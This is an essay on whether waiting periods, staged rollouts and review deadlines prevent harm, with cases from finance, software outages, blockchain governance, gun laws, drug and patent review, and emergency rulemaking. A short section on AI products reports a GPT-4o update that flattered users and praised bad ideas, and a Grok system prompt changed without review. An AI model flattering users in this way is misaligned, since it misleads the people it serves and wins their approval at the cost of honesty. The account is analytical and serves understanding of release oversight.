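In March 2020, investors withdrew money from prime funds so quickly that the Federal Reserve had to step in. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021) that the possibility of gates and fees made the run worse, even though no fund imposed either. Investors left faster when a fund was closer to the 30 percent line.

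Funds with few liquid assets are riskier anyway, so investors might have left them first even without a gate. Small savers provide a partial test. They also withdrew heavily, but no more from funds close to the threshold for a gate than from others, apparently because they did not follow the daily figures. This fits the idea that a gate prompts a run only among investors who follow those figures. However, savers who ignored the figures would also have missed the risk of low liquidity, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

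The gates also discouraged managers from using their funds' reserves in the kind of emergency the reserves were for. A fund keeps liquid assets to pay investors who leave, but using them would have brought the fund closer to a gate. The SEC concluded that this probably encouraged managers to sell less liquid assets instead, possibly at bad prices (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023).

The SEC (2023) removed the gates on 12 July 2023 and required funds to hold more liquid assets. Its chief economist, Jessica Wachter, explained that investors who expected a gate or fee had sold more aggressively to secure their cash, according to PLANADVISER. Some institutional funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals in a day exceed 5 percent of the fund. Investors cannot see that day's total before they decide, so it is harder for them to withdraw before the fee applies. The fee also makes departing investors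 pay the cost of selling assets quickly, which reduces the advantage of leaving first.

### When people cannot get out first

For a limit to start a rush, people must see it coming, have time to act, and stand to lose something by acting too late. The rush is weaker if any of these is missing. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard in Chicago paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds at about 2:45 p.m. Few people could have anticipated the pause, and they lost almost nothing by waiting five seconds. Prices rebounded within minutes, although one episode is not enough to establish that the pause was the reason.

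A short automatic halt can also let a temporary problem end by itself. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which a burst of mistaken orders sets off *stop-loss* orders, which investors place in advance to sell if the price falls too far. Halting the market reduces the price swing because both kinds of order run out during the halt. But this result depends on the simulation's assumption that the mistakes last for a fixed time, whereas Knight's router would have kept sending mistaken orders when the market reopened.

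Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, studied real trading and found that halting a single share may not improve later trading in that share, but in a falling market it helps prevent trouble from spreading to others.

Waiting periods that apply to every case, such as the one for large mergers or a bank's hold on suspect payments, give people less reason to rush, because hurrying does not shorten the wait. People can still rush to act before such a rule takes effect, as an AI developer might with a release.

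Keeping a threshold secret would stop traders from rushing to trade before it is reached, but exchanges, brokers and futures markets need to know the rules to stop and restart together. As a compromise, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting trading when volatility reaches a set level instead of when the price does. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect. Chen similarly recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading and set wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move a lot.

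## Does slowing software changes prevent failures?

Unlike a stock exchange, which has to halt trading for everyone at once, a software company can send a change to a few machines first. In such a staged rollout, engineers might go from 1 percent of machines to 10 percent and then to all of them, pausing for an hour or a day at each step. They call the first group the *canary*, after the birds miners carried to detect poisonous gas. If something goes wrong, they *roll back*, returning the affected machines to the previous version.

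Releasing a change in stages limits the harm only if the fault shows up in the first group before the next group gets the change. Rolling back works only if there is a safe earlier version, as there was for the A320, and the machines can still receive it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1 percent of the total, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

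CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released updates in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own employees and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was instead a data file describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike sent these files to all customers at once so that they could respond quickly to new threats. Customers could not delay the files, even if they kept the program a version or two behind.

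The faulty file required the program to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked for the same reason. The faulty file required the program to compare the 21st value, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

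A canary stage, which sends an update to a small share of machines first, would almost certainly have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's file, because machines crashed soon after receiving it. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Running the same internal tests for another week would not have found the fault.

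Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the affected product's Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike now sends each of these files to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, pausing between them to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. As a result, some customers will wait longer for protection against a new attack.

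### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare made a similar mistake on 18 November 2025. The company estimates that it carries and protects traffic for roughly 20 percent of websites (Krebs on Security, 2025). Its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which then added extra entries to a file that Cloudflare used to detect bots. The file doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems copied it to every machine on the network. The new file exceeded a size limit in the software, which then failed, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (quoted in Willison, 2025). The outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services (ThousandEyes, *The Internet Report*, 2025).

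Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually. Its systems made a new copy of the file every few minutes, and each copy was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack. The gradual database rollout made the fault harder to diagnose, and it did not contain the fault because the file itself was not rolled out gradually.

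Both companies released a data file with less caution than they would have used for a new program, although a bad data file can stop a program just as bad code can.

### What surveys of software teams found

Many companies also slow changes before release by requiring approval from a senior manager or a *change advisory board*, a group from outside the team that wrote the code. The best-known evidence against this practice comes from DORA, a research group now at Google Cloud that surveys software professionals every year.

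Forsgren, Humble and Kim found in *Accelerate* that teams needing outside approval released less often, took longer to get each change to users and recovered more slowly from failures. But their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. They conclude that outside approval is worse than having no approval process.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) repeated the test with a new survey. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers", and the report again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data also supported the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release their work in larger batches.

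In the 2019 survey, almost 1,000 people reported how often their team released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long repairs took, and what percentage of changes caused a problem that needed fixing. The researchers sorted the answers into four levels of performance and tested which working practices predicted those levels.

Two of these four measures are about speed, so a slow approval process could get a team rated a low performer even if it prevented some failures. The separate finding about failure rates avoids this problem, but the survey recorded approvals and failures at the same time, and companies often add approvals after something has gone wrong, as DORA acknowledges. Approval could therefore reduce failures at troubled companies and still leave them with no fewer failures than other companies.

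The researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. The sample therefore probably overrepresented teams already using the methods DORA recommends. The stated 3 percent margin of error would be right only for a random sample.

A failure rate also leaves out severity. A misplaced button that needs a quick fix and a file that crashes 8.5 million computers each count as one failed change. The surveys are good evidence against sending every routine change to a committee, but they provide little evidence about whether outside experts prevent rare disasters, the main concern at a nuclear plant.

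DORA recommends having another member of the same team approve each change and using automated tests to catch errors early. A colleague who works on the same code can often review a small change the same day, and is more likely to understand it than a committee that sees dozens of changes at once.

### Why small changes can be safer

Suppose a team makes 100 edits, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a failure. If the team releases them together, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will cause a failure, and engineers will then have to search through all 100 or undo them all. If the team releases the edits one at a time, it will still have one failure on average, but the engineers will know which edit caused it and can reverse that edit without undoing the others.

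Reversing a faulty software change works only if the fault shows up before many later edits depend on that change, and if people can undo the damage. Some failures, like Knight Capital's, do most of their harm before engineers can work out what to reverse.

### Code written with AI

AI tools let programmers produce more changes, but DORA has found that the changes also go wrong more often. Its 2024 research estimated that every 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 percent rise in "instability", a measure of failed changes and unplanned repairs, and with 1.5 percent slower software delivery. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) instead associates greater use of AI with faster delivery, but still with more instability.

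The DORA researchers found no evidence for one defence of this trade, that failures matter less when AI helps people fix them quickly. Instability harmed products and contributed to burnout as much when people used AI heavily as when they used it less.

DORA nevertheless calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth", because nearly 40 percent of respondents belonged to groups that did well on both. This is good evidence that a team can be both fast and reliable, but it doesn't show that a team can speed up without becoming less reliable. The findings on AI suggest that many teams became less reliable as they sped up.

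A sample calculation in DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent when a company adopts AI. InfoQ (2026) puts the resulting downtime cost in the example at $344,000. If the company also makes more changes, the number of failures grows faster than the failure rate. Going from 100 changes a month to 125, for example, would raise failures from 5 a month to 7.5, a 50 percent increase.

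More recent data are somewhat better. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes 22 million automated workflows that software teams ran in August 2026 on CircleCI, a testing service. The success rate for code on teams' main branches, the shared versions they release from, had recovered from a five-year low. But most teams were not releasing faster, because they were starting work more quickly than they could review and combine it. CircleCI sells tools for this problem, and its figures cover tests before release, not failures that users experience.

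### Timelocks on blockchains

Some blockchain services are programs that hold users' money and follow fixed rules, with no company able to intervene. Holders of a service's tokens vote on changes to its program. A *timelock* is a waiting period, often two days, that the code enforces between a successful vote and the change taking effect. During that time, users who dislike the change can withdraw their money, and programmers can check the change for hidden malicious code.

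Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, delayed emergency proposals before approval, when the delay was needed afterward. Ordinary proposals took effect after a full voting period, but Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes an emergency route that let a proposal at least 24 hours old take effect at once if its supporters held two thirds of the votes.

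On 16 April 2022, an attacker prepared a proposal that would hand over the funds of Beanstalk, a stablecoin protocol, and disguised it as a donation to Ukraine. The developers later said they had found the proposal "very strange" but did not realise an attack was in progress, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. After the 24-hour waiting period, the attacker took out a *flash loan*, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. Halborn reports that this money bought control of 79 percent of the votes. In one transaction, the attacker approved the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts Beanstalk's loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

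The wait came before the decisive vote, so for 24 hours observers saw only an odd proposal without enough support to pass. Even a one-minute delay after the vote would have stopped this attack, because the attacker needed the proposal to take effect before the loan was due. An attacker who already owned enough tokens could have waited, but other users would then have had time to see the result and react.

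In 2021, a waiting period delayed the repair of a bug at Compound, a lending service. An approved change at the end of September introduced the bug, which let some users claim far too many of the service's tokens as rewards. It initially put about $80 million at risk. The founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change to the program took seven days. On 3 October, while users waited for a repair, someone triggered a routine function that made roughly another $68 million of tokens available to claim.

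The faulty change had gone through the same process without anyone spotting the bug, so the delay slowed the repair without having prevented the error. Compound needed a way to pause payments immediately, much as a regulator can ground an aircraft without approving a new design. A pause would also have been a safer emergency power for Beanstalk, whose emergency route allowed any change, including giving away the money.

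### Waiting to install an update

Users can also impose a delay on themselves. Programmers build most software from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections. Attackers sometimes take over a package author's account and publish a malicious version, which thousands of programs may then install automatically.

On 8 September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of chalk and debug, two of the most widely used JavaScript packages. People noticed and removed them within hours, so a developer who always waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them. That month the makers of pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, added a setting that rejects any version younger than an age the user chooses.

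Even if everyone waited to install new packages, security companies would probably still find malicious code, because they scan packages automatically and don't need a victim to install them first. But many ordinary bugs appear only when people use the software, so a general delay of a week might just mean that everyone finds them a week later.

Waiting is dangerous when the new version fixes a security flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but AI made them faster and more persistent and reduced their costs. A week later, the NCSC was urging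 organisations to install fixes within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

Software fixes are too numerous for a committee to examine each one, but an IT department can still install an update on a few machines for an hour before sending it to the rest. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

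Organisations can also delay routine updates and let security fixes through at once. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, makes this distinction. It has to rely on a separate public notice of the flaw, because otherwise an attacker could skip the wait by labelling a malicious version a security fix.

A hurried fix can itself cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They made one change through a system that updates the entire network within seconds, and it caused errors for customers who accounted for 28 percent of the company's web traffic. The outage lasted about 25 minutes. It came 17 days after a larger one, before Cloudflare had finished its work to roll out such changes gradually.

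### Changes to AI products

AI companies face the same problem when they update chatbots, whose failures can be harder to detect than a crash. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. On 28 April, OpenAI began to restore an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

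OpenAI said it had tested the update and tried it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because the measured results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had therefore used a canary group but measured the wrong thing. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a longer trial with the same measures would probably have given the same favourable result. The useful warning came from testers, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the numbers. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the other results looked good.

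xAI had a review process, but someone went around it. The company runs Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, and steers it with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. Changing the prompt requires no retraining and can affect every answer immediately. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt was responsible and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review. It had already blamed an employee for another unapproved prompt change that February.

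xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, promising controls to stop employees from changing them without review, and setting up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. The controls matter most, because a timelock holds back a change whether or not its author respects the rules, while xAI had relied on employees to follow them. A delay would also have needed someone to use it. xAI dated the May change to about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, so an hour's wait would have helped only if a colleague had been awake to read the new prompt.

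## Does waiting change what people decide?

A delay on changes to Grok's prompt could have worked even without a reviewer if the employee had changed their mind during the wait. Waiting can affect the decisions of the person who wants something as well as those of the people who review it. Researchers have studied the first effect mostly in gun buyers, and the second in officials who review drugs and patents.

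### Gun buyers

US states with a handgun waiting period typically make buyers wait two to seven days. Someone who is furious or suicidal today may feel differently by the end of the week. If waiting helps, gun deaths should fall in states that adopt a waiting period, relative to states that don't.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, made this comparison for every change in state law from 1970 to 2014. They subtracted the change in death rates in other states from the change in the adopting states, so they would not mistake a nationwide trend for an effect of the law. They also adjusted for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and several other factors. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent.

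States that choose a waiting period may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. The Brady Act provides a better test because it was a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between February 1994 and November 1998. For this period, Luca and colleagues again estimated a 17 percent fall in gun homicides, and a 6 percent fall in gun suicides. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers apparently did not switch weapons. The Act also required background checks, so the effect of the wait is hard to separate from the effect of the checks, although some states had instant checks without a wait.

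Other researchers have not found the same effect on homicide. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, also counted delays from licensing requirements. They found that purchase delays reduced firearm suicides by 2 to 5 percent, with no significant rise in other suicides and no significant change in homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates the effect from the fifth year after a law takes effect. Its central estimate for gun homicides is a 1 percent fall, with a 95 percent range from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The 17 percent fall lies outside that range.

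The evidence on suicide is more consistent, but the effect is small. The 2024 estimate is a 2 percent fall in gun suicides, with a range from a 9 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. Luca and colleagues' suicide result did not hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Compta and Hadah (2025) found a significant fall among men but not in the whole population. At the high end, Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry May Prevent Firearm Suicides* describes research covering 1981 to 2024 that associates waiting periods with 13 percent lower rates.

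Arnold and Priestley's 2025 estimate is closer to the middle. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports that they found gun suicides fell by about 5 percent and all suicides by 2 percent. Slightly more than half of Americans who kill themselves use a gun, so a 5 percent fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by about 2.5 percent if nobody switched to another method. The two estimates suggest that few people switched. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, which is consistent with some people near the border buying elsewhere to avoid the wait.

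A small effect on all gun suicides could still be a large effect on the people who have to wait, because a waiting period does nothing to stop someone who already owns a gun. Suppose one gun suicide in ten involves a gun bought within the past few days. A waiting period that reduced all gun suicides by 4 percent would then have prevented 40 percent of the deaths it could affect.

### The right to cancel a purchase

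Consumer law often puts the pause after the decision instead. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule, Americans who buy from a door-to-door seller generally have three business days to cancel. EU law gives online shoppers fourteen days. But customers seldom use these rights. For an article published in 2014, the legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that have to offer a cooling-off period, and most reported that few buyers cancelled.

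A wait before a purchase and a right to cancel afterwards have different effects on people who do nothing. A gun buyer has to return to the shop to collect the weapon, so a buyer who loses interest can stay at home. A customer who regrets buying a vacuum cleaner has to contact the seller and perhaps send it back. Suppose 20 buyers in 100 change their minds within three days, but only a quarter of those 20 would cancel. A wait would stop all 20 purchases, while a right to cancel would undo five. The wait would also prevent some purchases by people who still wanted the product but didn't bother to come back.

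A right to cancel may be useful even if few people use it. Most customers may be happy with what they bought, and salespeople may use less pressure when they know that customers can cancel. But the right protects people only if they can undo the harm, so it wouldn't work for suicide or for any technology that could do lasting damage on the day it is released.

### Drug reviewers and their deadlines

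Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from rules that limit how long a review may take, which is the opposite of a waiting period. If reviewers make worse decisions when they have less time, giving them more time should help, at least up to a point.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In 1992, after complaints that patients were waiting too long for new drugs, Congress let the agency charge companies fees and tied the money to review deadlines. Reviewers had six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others, and they had to meet the deadline for nine applications out of ten. In 1997, Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten months.

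Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed this in a letter the same year, with evidence that the result was not robust.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with more data and found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Drugs submitted before 1992 showed no such peak.

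They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs approved under the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, and 6.9 times the odds of coming off the market for safety reasons. The 6.9 estimate is very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.5 to 32.

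Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from hurrying the last stage of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label, including its warnings, and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that deadlines led them to rush the labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that Carpenter and colleagues had used data with several clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were defending their agency's record, but other researchers can check their objections against the data.

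Alternatively, reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and still be debating the doubtful ones as the deadline approaches. Approvals of riskier drugs would then cluster before deadlines even if nobody rushed.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by studying dates unrelated to how long a review has lasted. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued almost 19 percent of their drug approvals in December, compared with the 8 percent expected from an even spread. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in the Asian countries rose in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither rose before the other's holiday. Regulators were apparently finishing pending work before their own holidays.

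Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more novel or harder to review. The safety result is weaker than the timing result because doctors and patients report more problems with popular drugs. Cohen and colleagues add that if regulators are usually too cautious, the rush might leave patients better off overall by getting useful drugs approved sooner.

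### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The evidence is stronger for patent examiners. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application according to the technology and the examiner's grade, and cuts them by 10 to 15 percent with each promotion. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions to see whether they became more lenient.

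Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million patent applications decided between 2002 and 2012. In artificial intelligence, for example, an examiner had 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. Supervisors assign most applications at random within a field, so examiners don't get easier ones after a promotion.

Frakes and Wasserman report that the share of patent applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points as examiners' hours per application fell by about half. A 2014 version of their analysis put the rise at nearly 8 points after accounting for experience, so its size depends on the method. Examiners with fewer hours also searched less for earlier inventions. They were less likely to reject an application as obvious, which takes a lot of time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier publications. US law presumes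 that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant it.

Promotions also bring higher pay and, at the senior grades, less supervision. But grant rates rose even with promotions that left supervision unchanged. Examiners who stayed at the top grade continued to get pay rises, yet they granted fewer patents over time. So neither pay nor experience explains the pattern well.

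The additional patents may have been justified, so Frakes and Wasserman compared the examiners' decisions with those of the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After an examiner was promoted, a smaller share of the inventions they approved also received patents in Europe and Japan. This suggests that at least some of the additional patents were weak.

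An application can spend several years at the US patent office, but the examiner works on it for an average of nineteen hours. A waiting period is likewise useful only if reviewers have enough working hours to spend on each case. Three full-time reviewers have about 1,000 working hours in sixty days. If twenty applications arrive at once, the reviewers can spend about fifty hours on each.

### From people to organisations

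A gun buyer's anger or despair may pass within days without anyone intervening. A company that wants to launch an airliner will still have its budget, workforce and customer orders after sixty days, and a government may want a weapon for decades. The handgun studies therefore give little reason to expect an organisation to change its mind just because it has to wait. The case for making organisations wait rests mostly on what reviewers can find and what others can learn in the meantime.

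This is an inference, since none of these researchers studied a company that had to wait before releasing a product. The research on reviewers is also indirect, because it measures what happens when people have less time. Patent examiners who go from 40 hours to 20 may miss a lot, but engineers who already have five years to certify an aircraft may gain very little from another two months.

Organisations may also hurry for reasons that soon pass. A company may bring a launch forward to upstage a rival, and a government may take a drastic measure in a crisis that is over within a week. The drug regulators who hurried to finish pending work before Thanksgiving worked for large organisations with formal procedures, yet they still seem to have acted on a passing urge. If so, a wait could help an organisation the same way it helps a gun buyer.

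This objection is convincing for sudden decisions, such as an emergency order or a late-night change to a chatbot's prompt. It is less convincing for planned ones, because a company that knows it must wait sixty days can give notice sixty days earlier. Someone who buys a gun in anger can't plan ahead in this way. The company's early notice would still help reviewers if the rules required the company to submit the finished product and leave it unchanged, as Jefferson wanted Congress to do with its bills.

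## How does urgency get decisions past oversight?

A company that plans ahead can absorb a waiting period by giving notice early. Someone who hasn't planned, or who would rather avoid a review, can say that there is no time for one. The worry about such claims runs as follows:

1. Oversight takes time.
2. Nearly every system of oversight has an emergency exception.
3. The person who wants to act often judges whether there is an emergency.
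4. People will therefore claim urgency more often than they should.

The first premise is true of most reviews by people, though an automatic check on a broker's order takes a fraction of a second. The second is close to true. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) reports that nine out of ten modern constitutions contain emergency provisions. But Compound's code had no emergency exception, so its users waited seven days for a repair while it kept losing money.

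Who decides whether a required step can be skipped depends on the institution. A US senator who wants to amend the chamber's rules without notice needs the consent of every other senator. A US federal agency that wants to skip public comment on a new regulation decides for itself whether that is justified, and a court may review the decision months later, if at all.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a false claim of urgency harms the claimant less than waiting would. The evidence is most useful on this point, because the harm to the claimant from a false claim varies a great deal.

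### Regulations without public comment

U.S. agencies normally have to propose a regulation, take public comments, and wait at least thirty days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. The wait is sixty days for a major rule, typically one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. An agency can skip the comments for "good cause" if it finds that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

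The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) estimates that between 2003 and 2010, agencies published 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without first publishing a proposal. They cited good cause for 77 percent of those major rules and 61 percent of those other rules. Agencies therefore used the good cause exception for about 27 percent of all major rules and about the same share of all other rules.

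GAO looked closely at 92 major rules that cited good cause, and agencies said they were responding to an emergency in only 19 of them. In 36 cases, a law had set a deadline that the agency said left no time for comments, and in 31, a law had already prescribed the rule's content. (Some rules fell into more than one category.) When Congress requires an agency to act within ninety days, for example, it creates real time pressure that the agency can then cite as a reason to skip public comment.

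Even a real emergency can leave more time than a claim of urgency suggests. The Interior Department published new drilling safety rules on 14 October 2010, 177 days after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began, without first taking public comment. A thirty-day comment period would have lengthened the process by about a sixth. In the department's defence, the government had just lifted its ban on deepwater drilling, and waiting would have meant either extending the ban or letting companies drill under the old rules.

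Agencies often invite comments after the rule is in force. This is better than not asking, but the agencies have less reason to listen. In the 2012 sample, agencies asked for comments on 77 major rules and never responded to the comments on 26 of them. One of the 26, which defined a "pre-existing condition" for the Affordable Care Act, had received comments from 4,627 people and organisations.

Agencies issued many more major rules without a prior proposal during the pandemic, but the increase did not last. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 128 such rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued between three and ten a year before the pandemic, 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, and then returned to about the earlier level. The drop after the emergency eased counts against the idea that agencies will take every chance to avoid public comments.

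Some of the temporary rules stayed in place, though. Of the 116 that agencies issued as "interim" rules, 64 were not followed by a final version. Agencies also told the public less about the hurried rules. Only 33 percent of the pandemic relief rules included information about costs and benefits, compared with 93 percent of the interim rules issued before the pandemic. GAO did not judge in either audit whether the claims of good cause were justified, so its counts don't show how often agencies abused the exception.

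### Good cause since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, without public comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) finds that few agencies have used the exception this way so far, but that several have stretched it in other ways.

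In July 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed deadlines for steel plants to meet a 2024 rule on emissions. It did so without first taking public comment, which it said was impracticable because the plants would have trouble complying in time. Environmental groups sued that month, arguing that the agency lacked good cause to skip this step. The EPA meanwhile took comments and issued a final rule in December. On 17 July 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the July rule as moot, writing that even if the EPA had lacked good cause, "we could provide no meaningful relief".

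The plants had five months of postponed deadlines under the first rule, and no court ever decided whether the emergency was genuine. Courts sometimes strike down rules because the claimed emergency was not genuine. *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Coghlan, 2025) explains that they are less likely to do so once the agency has taken comments afterwards and issued a replacement. An agency that wants a quick, temporary change therefore risks very little by claiming good cause.

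It is harder to say whether the practice has become more common. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) counted 182 rules that skipped public comment out of roughly 600 final rules in the administration's first six months, or about 30 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), the advocacy group that published the count, covered only six agencies that deal with science, so the figure isn't comparable with the 44 percent of minor rules in the earlier audit and doesn't by itself show an increase.

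Some officials have avoided public comment without claiming urgency, in ways that a tighter emergency exception would not have prevented. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that efforts to control immigration and the border qualified for a separate exception, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*. A month later, the Energy Department repealed a rule about shower heads and gave no reason except that the president had ordered it.

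### Buying in a hurry

Governments normally have to let suppliers compete for a contract. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals around the world were short of masks and gowns, and a government that spent weeks comparing bids would have lost the supplies to another buyer. British law let departments award contracts without competition in cases of extreme urgency.

In November 2020, the UK's National Audit Office reported on how government departments had used their power to award urgent contracts without competition. By the end of July 2020, departments had awarded £17.3 billion in new pandemic contracts, £10.5 billion of it this way. For protective equipment, officials had set up a "high-priority lane" for companies that ministers, members of parliament, peers and senior officials had recommended. About one in ten companies in this lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in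 a hundred of the others.

The auditors found no evidence that ministers had taken part in the purchasing decisions. The High Court ruled in January 2022 that the lane had treated suppliers unequally and was unlawful, though it thought the two companies in the case would very likely have won their contracts anyway. The shortage, which hardly anyone disputes, was a reason to buy quickly, but it doesn't by itself explain why a company with a political contact should be considered first.

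Scrutiny after contracts were awarded was also slow. Departments published only about a quarter of the larger contracts within the government's own ninety-day limit. Competitors who might have complained about an award, or offered a better price for the next contract, often didn't know the award had been made.

### States of emergency

A head of government who declares a state of emergency can usually act without some of the normal checks by parliament and the courts. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise have begun to erode in a given year, 7 in 100 would do so under a state of emergency.

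Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) identified declining democracies using ratings from V-Dem, a project that surveys more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. It found 54 cases of substantial decline or collapse, matched them to records of emergency declarations, and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. The estimate at that stage was 59 percent, so the figure depends somewhat on the analysis.

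The main difficulty is that causation could run the other way. A leader who already intends to dismantle a democracy may declare an emergency to help do so, and adjusting for a country's wealth does not account for its leader's intentions. A riot or an attempted coup can also lead to both an emergency declaration and democratic decline. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) acknowledge the problem in their title, *When Democracy has a Fever*, since a fever is a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse.

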